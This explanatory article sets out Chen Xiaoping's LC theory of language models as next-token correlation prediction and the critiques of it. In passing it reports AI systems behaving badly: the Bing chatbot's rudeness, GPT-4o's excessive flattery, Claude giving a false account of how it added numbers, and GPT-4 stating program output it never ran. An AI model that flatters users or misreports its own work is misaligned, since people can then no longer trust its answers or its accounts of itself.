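# Chen Xiaoping's account of large language models as correlation prediction

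## Who Chen Xiaoping is and what the theory sets out to explain

Chen Xiaoping (陈小平) is a Chinese roboticist who in 2023 proposed LC, a formal theory with three axioms about how large language models work. A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. The theory's central claim is that a language model works only by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from numbers that measure how strongly pieces of text go together. Chen draws conclusions from this about where people should not rely on language models and how industry and government should handle them.

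The difficulty that prompted the theory is the sheer opacity of these programs. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how the units affect one another. Chen (2024), in *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新*, puts their number at anywhere from several billion to several hundred billion, and observes that nobody can find out how a model works, or why it sometimes behaves so oddly, by looking at them. (Chen also writes that each parameter lies between 0 and 1. That is a slip, since real parameters can be negative or larger than 1, but it does no harm to the point about opacity.)

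Chen came to this problem from robotics. He is a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, where he directs the robotics laboratory, and chief AI scientist at the Guangdong Academy of Sciences. His faculty page, USTC's *陈小平*, mentions two robots, KeJia (可佳) and JiaJia (佳佳), and twelve world titles at RoboCup, the international robotics competition. He also chaired the Chinese RoboCup committee and was general chair of RoboCup in 2008 and 2015, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Xiaoping Chen*, a profile from his 2021–2022 fellowship.

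Chen's public role in ethics began in 2018, when he took on setting up an ethics committee under the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) and drawing up guidelines, as Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019) reported. Hou Naizhen (侯, 2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, dates the committee's founding to 26 May 2019 and names Chen as its director. Chen then described the mission of AI ethics as both getting AI to do good and keeping it from doing harm. He still headed the committee in late 2024, by which time its name covered governance as well as ethics. USTC's press published his textbook, 人工智能伦理导引 ("Introduction to AI Ethics"), in 2021, and the university's AI ethics site recommends it on a page of expert picks, USTC's *专家推荐*.

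The robots influenced Chen's thinking about ethics. Hou reports that participants in an experiment with the robot JiaJia did not mistake it for a human, but did not feel it was a mere thing either. Chen took this as a sign that a third category of being, neither person nor object, might emerge.

### How a language model produces text

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a character or a punctuation mark. In *大语言模型推理机制探索*, Zhang (2026), a philosopher of logic who builds on Chen's theory, gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "I want to go online, please open the browser." The sentence is split into eight tokens: "I", "want", "go online", the comma, "please", "open", "browser" and the full stop.

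The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions of each next token in an enormous body of text. Chen suggests two thirds of the text on the internet to give an idea of the scale. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. This stage produces a base model.

Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it on additional data so that its answers suit people better. Chen considers human feedback the most important data for this, and OpenAI made ChatGPT by using it to fine-tune several base models. Zhang divides this later training into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

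Prompting comes last and does not change the parameters. The user, or software acting for the user, adds hints to the question to get a better answer. Chen's Chinese term for it, 激发, roughly means "stimulating" the network.

The finished model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a score for each candidate token based on all the text so far. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. Zhang notes that most systems choose among the high-scoring tokens instead of always taking the top one, with settings that differ from model to model. The same question can therefore get different answers.

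Chen illustrates the scores with a corpus of two sentences. "I want to go online, please open the browser" has a probability of 0.6, and "I want to listen to songs, please open the speaker" has a probability of 0.4. (The example depends on Chinese using the same verb for opening a browser and turning on a speaker.) "Want" always follows "I" in this corpus, so Chen gives that pair a correlation degree of 1. "I" has a degree of 0.6 with "go online" and 0.4 with "listen to songs".

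Given the words "I want to listen to songs, please open", the model predicts "speaker". The word "open" alone would favor "browser", by 0.6 to 0.4, but "listen to songs" has a correlation degree of 1 with "speaker" in this context. In this small example, the model's prediction is always right. Chen calls this step correlation prediction (关联度预测). The English abstract of the same paper, *Logical Enhancement of Large Language Models and Industrial Innovation* (Chen, 2024), translates it as the more familiar "next token prediction".

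Chen presents the example as a simplification, and it is a large one. He describes the base model as storing the correlation degrees, but a real network does not look up word pairs in a table. It uses its parameters to compute new scores for every context, including long contexts that never occurred in the training text, where counts of how often one word followed another would not help.

### Brute force, training and closed settings

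Well before ChatGPT, Chen had divided AI into two families. In what he calls brute-force methods (强力法), people write knowledge down explicitly and a program reasons or searches over it, as in theorem provers and planning programs. In training methods (训练法), the program's behaviour comes from data, as in language models.

Chen holds that brute-force methods are explainable and logically reliable, while training methods are currently neither. He calls a program logically reliable only if it never draws a false output from true inputs and is right every time on the task in question. A program that gets 999 out of 1,000 sums right is therefore not logically reliable.

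The families are less distinct than this suggests. Chen lists retrieval-augmented generation among his brute-force components. In this method, software looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which then writes the answer, and this second step is clearly a training method.

In a 2020 article on "closedness and strong closedness" in *CAAI Transactions on Intelligent Systems*, Chen argued that existing AI of both families is dependable only in closed settings. Roughly, a setting is closed when designers can represent everything relevant to the task explicitly and unambiguously. Chen still relied on this argument in 2024, when he restated it and gave separate reasons why the two families fail in open settings. Brute-force programs need logically well-formed input and fail when a description leaves a concept undefined or a condition unstated. Training methods need enough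 data, and Chen maintains that nobody can collect enough in an open setting.

Everyday language is an open setting in this sense, so Chen already had reason to think that more training text alone would not make a language model logically reliable. The LC theory of 2023 gave him a second reason for much the same conclusion, based on how a language model predicts tokens.

His favourite example of closedness is AlphaGo Zero, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and looks closed already. Chen's reason for denying this is the opponent. In the classical theory of planning, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

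*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*′) is the value of a possible next state *s*′, *T* is the probability that the action leads there, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The sum runs over all possible next states. In Go, *T* depends on what the opponent will do, and the program has no way of knowing that. AlphaGo Zero therefore works with a different quantity:

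*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *V*(*s*′) / *N*(*s*, *a*)

*N* is the number of times the program has tried the move in its simulations, and the sum now runs over the positions it reached in them. *V* is the estimated chance of winning from such a position, so *Q* is now an average win rate. *T*, which caused the difficulty, no longer appears. On Chen's reading, this change of definition closed the problem.

That seems a little hasty. In the simulations the program plays both sides, so the average still depends on an opponent, but one assumed to play like the program itself. This assumption is safe in Go because, with two players, opposed interests and nothing hidden, a move that holds up against the best reply will also hold up against worse ones. Most tasks outside games give no such guarantee, so closing their settings will be much harder. Chen would probably not object, since he emphasizes how much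 of that work people do. Chen (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, infers from the need for closed settings that the impressive abilities of existing AI do not come entirely from the machine's own learning.

### Two kinds of explanation

Chen distinguishes two kinds of explanation of a language model. A scientific explanation is for developers and describes how such models work in general. A causal explanation is for users and describes why a model produced a particular output. In the two-sentence corpus, a causal explanation of "speaker" would be that the user had mentioned songs, while a scientific explanation would be the general rule that takes any context to a next token.

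The LC theory offers only the scientific kind of explanation. A factory engineer cannot use it to find out why a system rejected a particular part.

Chen regards tokens, correlation degrees and correlation prediction as engineering concepts that help people follow the algorithm. In his view, they do not explain language models the way Newton's mechanics explained the motion of everyday bodies. He thinks a formal theory can come closer to that standard. With it, he says, pretraining and prompting are no longer black boxes, though fine-tuning still is.

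Chen's theory does not explain the training that follows pretraining, and this gap matters more than that training's share of computing time suggests. Zhang puts pretraining at 99% of the computing time that goes into a model, but fine-tuning is what turned base models into ChatGPT. Zhang also reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, owes its marked gains in reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Her 99% figure fits the models of early 2025, when she submitted the article, better than later ones, because developers have since come to use far more reinforcement learning. She maintains that such training leaves the underlying prediction mechanism unchanged. She may well be right, but a good part of what people want explained about recent models comes from this later training.

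Chen proposes testing any scientific explanation of language models against what he calls their strange performances, which are surprisingly good or bad results that nobody can account for. He says that his theory explains most of the strange performances researchers have found, and could even have predicted them, and that the few awkward cases do not contradict it. The claim about prediction would matter most, but it has the least support. The three tests Chen works through in detail all date from 2023, so in his 2024 paper he was explaining results he already had.

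Chen wants a scientific explanation of large language models because, he writes, hardly any technology has come into general use without one. He considers such an explanation a necessary condition for large-scale application.

This is doubtful as history. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors recommended it for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, which help to cause pain and inflammation. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines a century before there was a science of heat and work. Language models are also a counterexample, since ChatGPT had many millions of users before Chen's formal paper came out.

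The premise is easier to defend if it is limited to uses that need high accuracy. Chen's main concern is manufacturing, where he says users often demand answers that are at least 99.9% accurate. Such uses require grounds for trust beforehand. A known mechanism can provide them, but so can long experience and careful trials, as aspirin shows. Trials work well when future cases resemble those already tried. If Chen is right that language is an open setting, testers of a language model cannot count on that resemblance, and the argument for having a theory then depends on closedness rather than on the history of technology.

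### The main texts

Chen developed the theory and its consequences in a handful of short pieces:

- 2023: 大模型关联度预测的形式化和语义解释研究 ("Formalisation and semantic interpretation of correlation prediction in large models"), *CAAI Transactions on Intelligent Systems* 18(4): 894–900. This is the formal paper, with the three axioms.
- 2024: 大模型:从基础研究到治理挑战 ("Large models: from basic research to governance challenges"), in the CAAI's newsletter, 14(1): 2–9.
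- December 2024: the paper on logical enhancement, *Journal of Technology Economics* 43(12): 1–9, in which Chen applies the theory to manufacturing.
- 2025: 人工智能三原则 ("Three principles of artificial intelligence"), a four-page essay in the journal 探索与争鸣 that appears in the laboratory's list of publications, USTC Robotics Lab's *2025年论文发表* (2025).

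## The three axioms and what they say about meaning

The formulas below follow Chen's 2024 restatement of the LC axioms. Zhang reports the theorems of the 2023 paper and quotes some of Chen's remarks from it about the form of the system.

Let *A* be the context, a string of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, and let *b* and *c* be tokens that might come next. The first axiom concerns contextual correlation:

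0 ≤ *C*(*a*ᵢ, *b* | *A*) ≤ 1

*C*(*a*ᵢ, *b* | *A*) is the correlation degree between a single context token *a*ᵢ and the candidate *b*. The "| *A*" means the degree can change with the context, so "open" may correlate strongly with "speaker" in one text and hardly at all in another. The axiom assumes this number exists for every candidate and every token of every context.

The second axiom is combined monotonicity:

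if *C*(*a*ᵢ, *b* | *A*) ≤ *C*(*a*ᵢ, *c* | *A*) for every *i* from 1 to *n*, then *C*(*A*, *b*) ≤ *C*(*A*, *c*)

*C*(*A*, *b*) is the score of *b* against the whole context *A*. If *c* scores at least as high as *b* against each token in the context, then it also scores at least as high as *b* against the whole context.

The third axiom selects the output:

output = argmax over *b* of *C*(*A*, *b*)

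Under the third axiom, the system outputs the candidate with the highest overall score. Systems that keep the first two axioms and replace the third make up the pan-LC family. Chen counts ChatGPT as a member with its own third axiom. Systems that choose randomly among the high-scoring candidates also belong to the family.

### The browser and the speaker again

Chen's two-sentence corpus, with the browser sentence at 0.6 and the speaker sentence at 0.4, shows how much each axiom contributes. For the context "I want to listen to songs, please open", which is six tokens with the comma, there are two ways to fill in the degrees. One is to count pairs over the whole corpus, ignoring the rest of the context. The other is to count only the sentences that match the whole context, which leaves only the speaker sentence.

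| Context token | Browser, by pairs | Speaker, by pairs | Browser, whole context | Speaker, whole context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| want | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| listen to songs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| comma | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| please | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| open | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

With the pair counts, five tokens have higher degrees for "browser" and one has a higher degree for "speaker". The condition in axiom 2 fails in both directions, so the axiom doesn't determine which word should score higher. Adding the degrees gives a tie. Multiplying them gives "speaker", because the single zero for "browser" makes its product zero. A vote among the tokens gives "browser" by five to one. All three methods obey axiom 2, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

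With the whole-context degrees, all six tokens have higher degrees for "speaker" than for "browser", so axiom 2 applies. Chen's 2024 formula guarantees only that "speaker" scores at least as high as "browser", so the two could tie. Under Zhang's stricter wording, higher degrees for every token give a higher score, so "speaker" must score higher.

Pair counts also miss information that lies in a combination of tokens, which is a worse problem than ties. In a hypothetical corpus about a staircase lamp with two switches, "up, up: off" and "down, down: off" each have probability 0.4, while "up, down: on" and "down, up: on" each have 0.1. After "up, down:" the next word is always "on". Yet "up" as the first word occurs with "off" four times out of five, and "down" as the second word and the punctuation marks do too. Axiom 2 would therefore require "off" to score at least as high as "on", which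 is wrong.

Letting each degree depend on the whole context solves this, since every token in "up, down:" then has degree 1 with "on". But axiom 2 then constrains almost nothing. For any program that assigns probabilities to next tokens, both *C*(*a*ᵢ, *b* | *A*) and *C*(*A*, *b*) can be set to the probability it gives to *b* after *A*. Axiom 1 holds because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and axiom 2 holds because its "if" and its "then" now make the same comparison. The axioms therefore fit a crude table of word counts just as well as they fit a theorem prover that puts probability 1 on the next symbol of a valid proof.

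So Chen's conclusions about language models cannot follow from the axioms alone. They also depend on the informal claim that correlation degrees are statistical approximations of how strongly tokens go together in the training text. That claim does rule out some possibilities, but it is much harder to make precise.

Chen's theory takes its numbers as given, but a fuller mathematical account has to explain where they come from. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) define the architecture of next-token prediction models and explain how training fits them to data. In the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, a component called attention brings information from other tokens into the representation of each token. This is how a real model makes "open" count differently after "listen to songs".

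### One rule and a great many premises

In the 2023 paper, as Zhang quotes it, Chen describes LC as a system with one inference rule (axiom 2) and a huge number of premises (covered by axiom 1). LC relies mostly on its premises, whereas traditional logic and older AI systems rely mostly on a few general rules.

The stock of premises is huge even for the toy corpus. Its vocabulary of ten tokens allows a million contexts of length six. Each context needs sixty degrees, one for each pairing of a context token with a candidate, so contexts of this length alone require sixty million premises. The corpus has only two sentences, so almost none of these contexts occur in it, and counting gives no value for the rest.

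Chen also says that LC contains no variables. A rule with a variable might be "if the user wants to do *x*, open the device for *x*". It covers browsers and speakers, and it would cover a projector as soon as somebody asked to watch a film. LC has one set of premises about "browser" and another about "speaker", and nothing about "projector" follows from either. Chen calls this character "instance-based" (实例性). (The letters in the axioms look like variables too, but Chen presumably takes them as placeholders for particular tokens.)

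This is a fair description of the formal system, but less clearly of a language model, which computes its scores instead of looking them up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token contexts, thousands of times the number of parameters in even a very large model. The model can only score that many contexts by using regularities that hold across many of them. Some of those regularities may work rather like rules with variables.

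### Two results

Zhang reports two theorems from the 2023 paper. The first is that the system produces an output for every input. This holds because every candidate has a score in every context and the vocabulary is finite, so there is always a highest score (if several candidates tie, any of them will do). Real GPT-style networks also score every token in the vocabulary, as Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction* explains.

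Chen restates the theorem as the claim that a language model can answer any question, but with no guarantee that the answer is right. He thinks this suits chat, where a partner who often failed to reply would end the conversation, but not industry, where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

The restatement is too strong, because an output need not be an answer. "I don't know" and a refusal are also strings of tokens. The theorem also depends on the third axiom, which is the one that pan-LC systems may change. Whether a model always replies is therefore partly a design choice. For example, a selection rule could return nothing whenever the top score fell below 0.9, and axioms 1 and 2 would still hold.

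The second theorem concerns transitivity. In ordinary logic, if *P* yields *Q* and *Q* yields *R*, then *P* yields *R*, which is why a mathematician can prove a lemma once and use it anywhere. Pan-LC systems have only a weaker property, transitivity through extension of the context.

In the toy corpus, "I want to listen to songs, please" yields "open", and "open" on its own yields "browser". Ordinary transitivity would therefore put "browser" after the request for songs. In LC, however, "open" first joins the context, and the longer context yields "speaker". An intermediate result can be used only together with the text that led to it. This fits the common practice of having a model write out its intermediate steps, since each step becomes part of the context for the next.

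Chen contrasts this with the general transitivity of traditional inference. General transitivity also fails in default reasoning, which concerns what is normally true. For example, penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally fly. Since about 1980 AI researchers have built logics for such reasoning, and many of them give up general transitivity but keep a weaker version in which the intermediate conclusion is added to the original premises. LC looks much like them in this respect.

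### Meaning without concepts

Chen's 2024 paper compares pan-LC inference with logical reasoning point by point. For semantics, it lists model theory on the logic side, which gives words meaning by linking them to things. "Speaker" stands for a set of objects, and "this speaker is on" is true if that object belongs to the set of things that are on. Chen calls this kind of semantics conceptual. For pan-LC, the paper gives only a question mark and the remark "non-conceptual" (非概念化). In the toy corpus, "speaker" is associated with "listen to songs" and "open", but nothing connects the word to a box that makes sound.

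Linguists have long held that the words that appear around a word reveal much of its meaning. Chen claims that a language model has only these associations between words. This claim was easier to defend for the text-only models of early 2023 than for later models, many of which also train on images and sound and so associate the word "speaker" with pictures of speakers. Chen could answer that pictures are just more data to correlate, but then "associations between words" no longer describes everything the model has learned.

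Xu, another Chinese philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion through the history of ideas. *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models* treats the way these models represent tokens as a technical continuation of David Hume's empiricism. Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi, who thought the empiricists' notion of experience too thin, Xu argues that the models lack imagination and a grasp of what might have been. Xu sees this as the philosophical root of "hallucination", the tendency of models to generate made-up content. The comparison with Hume may even be too generous to the models as Chen describes them, because Hume held that ideas copy sense impressions before the mind associates them, whereas the tokens in LC are connected only to other tokens.

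The question mark in Chen's comparison is puzzling, because the title of the 2023 paper refers to a semantic interpretation and Zhang credits Chen with a formal one. Chen partly explains this in a note under the comparison, writing that nobody had yet established a semantics for pan-LC inference, but that the 2023 paper had already determined that the semantics would be non-conceptual. The 2023 interpretation apparently ruled out conceptual meaning without giving the whole pan-LC family the kind of semantics that model theory gives logic.

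"Semantics" can refer to what LC's formulas mean or to what the words in them mean to a model. In the first sense, *C*("listen to songs", "speaker" | *A*) = 1 means that a certain association has full strength. The second sense concerns what "listen to songs" and "speaker" mean to the model. Zhang uses the term both ways, reporting Chen's formal semantic interpretation but also writing that inference in a language model involves no semantics. Because the senses differ, both statements can be true. This solution to the puzzle is based on Chen's 2024 note and Zhang's 2026 summary, so the wording of the 2023 paper could still contradict it.

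### Weak consensus

Chen derives the idea of weak consensus (弱共识) from the non-conceptual view of meaning. A model learns the statistical associations between words from an enormous amount of human writing, so it agrees with most people about those associations. It agrees with them about nothing else, because it has no other kind of meaning. Two users can understand the same sentence from a model differently, and the model will accept both interpretations.

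Chen uses this to explain why language models are easy to use. Earlier software required strong consensus. A programmer had to learn exactly how the machine would interpret each command, and a misplaced bracket could stop a program from running. People need no such training to use a language model, and a request with a spelling mistake usually works.

Weak consensus can be only part of the explanation. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, held conversations by matching keywords and turning users' statements into questions. It shared even less meaning with its users than ChatGPT does, and anybody could talk to it, but people could not get much done with it. ChatGPT has learned much more about which words belong together and can use that knowledge better.

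Chen also uses weak consensus to explain why models tend to agree with users. He argues that if a model lacks most of what a user means, its meanings cannot conflict with the user's, so it does not disagree.

This explanation is weaker. To quarrel, a model only has to produce words that contradict the user's, and the internet is full of such exchanges. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that the year was still 2022 and became rude when the user objected. Agreeableness also changes with fine-tuning. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the update had made it excessively flattering. The model predicted tokens throughout, so token prediction alone cannot explain the change. A more likely cause is training on human ratings, because raters tend to reward agreement. Chen leaves this part of the process as a black box.

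### What the network does in between

The claim that a model has nothing beyond word associations is about what is inside the network. The training objective does not settle whether it is true, because training rewards good predictions however the network makes them.

*I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper on whether next-token prediction is enough to learn concepts that people can interpret, offers a useful way to think about this. *I Predict Therefore I Am* introduces a mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate the tokens of a text. Suppose text does arise that way, and let *k* stand for a possible concept. The ideal prediction is then

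*P*(*b* | *A*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *k*, *A*) *P*(*k* | *A*)

where the sum runs over the concepts. In Chen's corpus the concepts could be "wants the internet" and "wants music". Once the context contains "listen to songs", the probability of "wants music" is 1, and so is the probability of "speaker". A network might work out the concept first and then the word, or it might go straight from words to word. The prediction is the same in both cases, and so are the whole-context correlation degrees. Nobody can tell from the degrees which of the two the network does.

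Researchers therefore have to examine a model's internal activity, as the American company Anthropic did with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found internal activity that corresponded to "Texas", a word that was not in the question. When they replaced it with the activity for "California", the answer changed to "Sacramento". In another test, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and activity for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended differently.

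LC can express that "Dallas" has a high correlation degree with "Austin" in this context, but it can't express an intermediate step through "Texas". The evidence for that step is limited, since the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the intervention on "Texas" is hard to explain if the model goes directly from the words of the question to the answer.

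Chen can reasonably reply that the 2024 paper presents the axioms as a description of the general behaviour of language models and sets aside the details of particular ones. Such a description can be correct whatever the circuits do, just as a tide table can be correct without mentioning the Moon.

The reply creates a difficulty, because the same paper calls correlation prediction the "underlying mechanism" (底层机制) of language models and says that pretraining is no longer a black box. Both are claims about how the models work internally. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* gives axioms for judging such claims, which set out when a description counts as an interpretation of a network's mechanism. The description must capture, at least approximately, what the network computes, and it must be compositional, meaning that descriptions of the parts fit together into a description of the whole.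 LC does not meet the second requirement because it doesn't describe the parts.

The argument about meaning has the same problem, because a network could contain concepts even though LC contains none. Chen can still defend the narrower claim that the system lacks the link to the world that a person's words have. The "Texas" inside Claude came from training data, and the experiment does not show that it refers to the actual state in the way a Texan's word does. The interpretability findings are compatible with calling the system "non-conceptual" in this sense, but they count against the stronger claim that the network has nothing between one word and the next except their statistical association.

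## Whether models lack logic in principle or only needed better training

In the 2024 paper, Chen argues that language models lack logical ability and that more training data cannot give it to them. He starts from three tests that researchers ran on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, then compares language models with formal logic as a whole. The tested models are now several generations old, but Chen uses the tests to support a claim about every model that works by predicting tokens.

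### Three failures from 2023

Chen pairs each test with an axiom from the logic of knowledge. In the axioms, *K* stands for "the system knows that", *p* is any statement, ⊃ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". A model counts as knowing an answer if it gives that answer. Chen wants AI systems for industry to satisfy all three axioms.

Under *Kp* ⊃ *p*, whatever the system knows is true. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, put 27 negation signs in front of *p* and asked GPT-4 how many there were. It answered 28. An odd number of negations reverses a statement's meaning and an even number leaves it unchanged, so being off by one confuses *p* with not-*p*. Chen concludes that the model cannot count and therefore lacks mathematical ability, because counting underlies all arithmetic. Chen also concludes that it lacks logical ability, because it will confuse a statement with its negation.

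One miscount is weak evidence for this conclusion. The answer does break the axiom *Kp* ⊃ *p*, but so would any wrong answer, such as a wrong date for a battle. Once "knowing" means "answering", the axiom only requires that a system never answer wrongly.

The formula *Kp* ⊃ *KKp* requires that the system know what it knows. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT how many $6 toys a child could buy with $21 in savings and another $15. ChatGPT answered 5, then explained that 21 + 15 = 36 and 36 / 6 = 6. Chen finds this baffling because the model gave the wrong answer despite having the right one.

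The mistake is less baffling given the prompt, which ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is". ChatGPT had to produce a number before it had written any working, and a model cannot delete a token it has already produced. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake with a question about schoolchildren, answering 43 and then working out 49. When Qin and colleagues had it reason step by step before answering, it got 49. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 95.8%. The LC theory explains this rather well, since each written step becomes part of the context for the next.

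The axiom fits the example poorly. Nobody asked ChatGPT whether it knew the answer, so its two incompatible answers show little about whether it knows what it knows. Chen has better support for his inference that a model's explanation of an answer need not describe how it produced that answer. Anthropic's researchers later found a clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked for its method, it described the school method of carrying the one.

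The axiom ¬*Kp* ⊃ *K*¬*Kp* requires a system to know what it does not know, and so to stay silent when it has no answer. Arkoudas gave GPT-4 a set of eleven even numbers and asked how many of its subsets add up to 37. The answer is none, because even numbers never add up to an odd number. GPT-4 wrote a correct search program, which would have printed 0, but stated without running it that the output was 4. Asked to list the four subsets, it gave {2, 35} and others that totaled 37 but used numbers from outside the set. After many corrections it used only numbers from the set, but the totals were wrong. Of the tests, this one fits its axiom best, because GPT-4 kept answering when it should have given up.

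### What a model can check before it answers

Chen blames the subset failure on computational complexity. In his view, correlation prediction is a general-purpose algorithm that cannot check several constraints together, so GPT-4's answers met only one constraint at a time.

Transformers send every token through a fixed number of layers, so the computation per token does not grow with the difficulty of the question. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve.

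But the limit doesn't explain what went wrong here. Nobody knows a way to find a subset with a given total that stays fast on every large set, but checking a proposed subset only requires looking up its members and adding them, and TC⁰ circuits can do both.

How far a transformer can count depends on the method. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that if a transformer adds one in each layer, a model with *N* layers cannot count past *N*. Yehudai and colleagues describe a parallel method, in which the network represents each token in the vocabulary as a vector at right angles to all the others. Averaging these vectors over the text gives each token's share of it, and the network can work out the count from that share.

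This method is exact as long as the network has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. With more tokens than dimensions, the directions overlap and the counts interfere with one another. Exact counting then requires weights so large that training is very unlikely to find them. Real language models usually have several times as many tokens as dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini and Gemma models counted well in strings made of two symbols, but worse as the number of different symbols grew.

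Chen cites this paper as confirming that models cannot count and that transformers will struggle to fix this, but its result is narrower. A row of 27 identical signs looks more like the easy case than the hard one. Kozachinskiy (2025) proves in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can express any condition that combines polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds another. Suitable parameters therefore exist, but training may not find them.

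The limit on computation also loosens when a model writes out its steps, because the total computation then grows with the length of the working. To count the signs, the model can write "1, 2, 3" and so on up to 27, so that it only has to add one at each step. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that this makes perfect counting possible under ideal assumptions.

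Each additional written step also gives the model another chance to make an error. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work, it will complete a thousand steps without an error only 37% of the time. So although writing out steps answers the complexity argument, it does not make a model logically reliable.

### Chen's case for a difference in kind

Chen's main argument would survive even if developers fixed all three failures. Chen compares pan-LC inference with logical reasoning in seven respects:

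| | Pan-LC inference | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Tokens and strings of tokens | Propositions, i.e. judgements about the world |
| Source of the rules | Training on data, which gives a great many | People, who write a few by hand |
| Level of detail | Rules for particular instances | General rules for abstract patterns |
| Standard for inferring | Statistical correlation in context | Logical reliability |
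| Abstraction | Does not obey the axioms of logic or mathematics | Obeys them |
| Semantics | Unknown, but non-conceptual | Model theory, conceptual |
| Performance | Always responds, in line with the statistics | Every conclusion is reliable, but sometimes there is none |

From these differences Chen infers that the gap is one of kind, and that training on more data cannot close it.

The best support for the claim that models lack logic in principle comes from the fourth row. Logical reliability concerns every possible input. The form of the rule guarantees that *q* follows from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*", whatever *p* and *q* are. Scores learned from a finite body of text carry no such guarantee, so training can make errors rarer but cannot rule them out. Chen adds his older argument about open settings and cites a 2024 study in *Nature* that found larger models can be less reliable than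 smaller ones.

But a difference in mechanism doesn't settle what a model can do. The individual voltages in a computer chip don't represent propositions either, yet chips run theorem provers. Chen can reply that engineers designed the chip to follow logic, whereas nobody designed a language model's parameters to do so. That is a good reason to deny that a model is guaranteed to follow logic, but a much weaker reason to deny that training could ever produce logical ability, and Chen moves from the first conclusion to the second rather quickly.

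### The case for better training

Chen describes his opponents as believing that more parameters and more training will remove every defect of language models. A weaker and more plausible view is that the failures of 2023 came from how developers trained and used those models, and that different training can remove most of those failures. Even Arkoudas, whose tests supply two of Chen's three examples, limits his conclusion to GPT-4. He thinks it implausible that a language model will reason as well as a good engineer, but he treats this as an empirical question to be settled by testing each system.

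Trap problems give this version some support. In *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024) made small changes to ordinary mathematics problems so that they had no proper answer. For example, they changed "find the solution of *x*² + *x* = 3" to "find the integer solution", which doesn't exist. Chen reports an accuracy of 24.3% on such problems, citing an early version of the paper. In the October 2024 version, GPT-4 solved 36.0% of them, or 24.5% with a different model as judge. It had solved 70.3% of the original problems and 90.0% of simple questions about the concept behind each trap (such as whether √13 is an integer). So it mostly had the knowledge it needed, but often failed to combine it.

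A preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 67.7% of the traps through the website but only 38.1% through the API. Students who had no warning of the traps solved 83.8%. Telling GPT-4 that a problem might have no solution raised its score from 35.5% to 50.3%. These gains are hard to explain if models lack logic in principle.

Training on more data of the same kind worked less well. When Zhao and colleagues added a thousand trap problems to a small model's training data, its score on traps rose from 6% to 29%, but its score on ordinary problems fell from 41% to 33%. This looks more like learning to suspect traps than learning logic, and Chen could fairly cite it as support for his account.

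Chen attributes such failures to badly formed questions. He also cites a puzzle by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, in which a farmer wants to take two chickens across a river in a boat that holds one person and two animals. The model's answer was at least five crossings, when one is enough. Chen's explanation is that the question doesn't specify that a farmer is a person or that chickens are animals. A likelier explanation is that the puzzle resembles the famous one about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, where one crossing is not enough. This explanation would support correlation prediction better than Chen's does.

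### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the theory

The strongest evidence for the training view comes from reinforcement learning, which the LC theory leaves out. According to *DeepSeek‑R1* (2025), reinforcement learning without human examples of reasoning led a model to reflect on its work, verify it and change strategy. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming contests, the model outperformed comparable models trained on human demonstrations.

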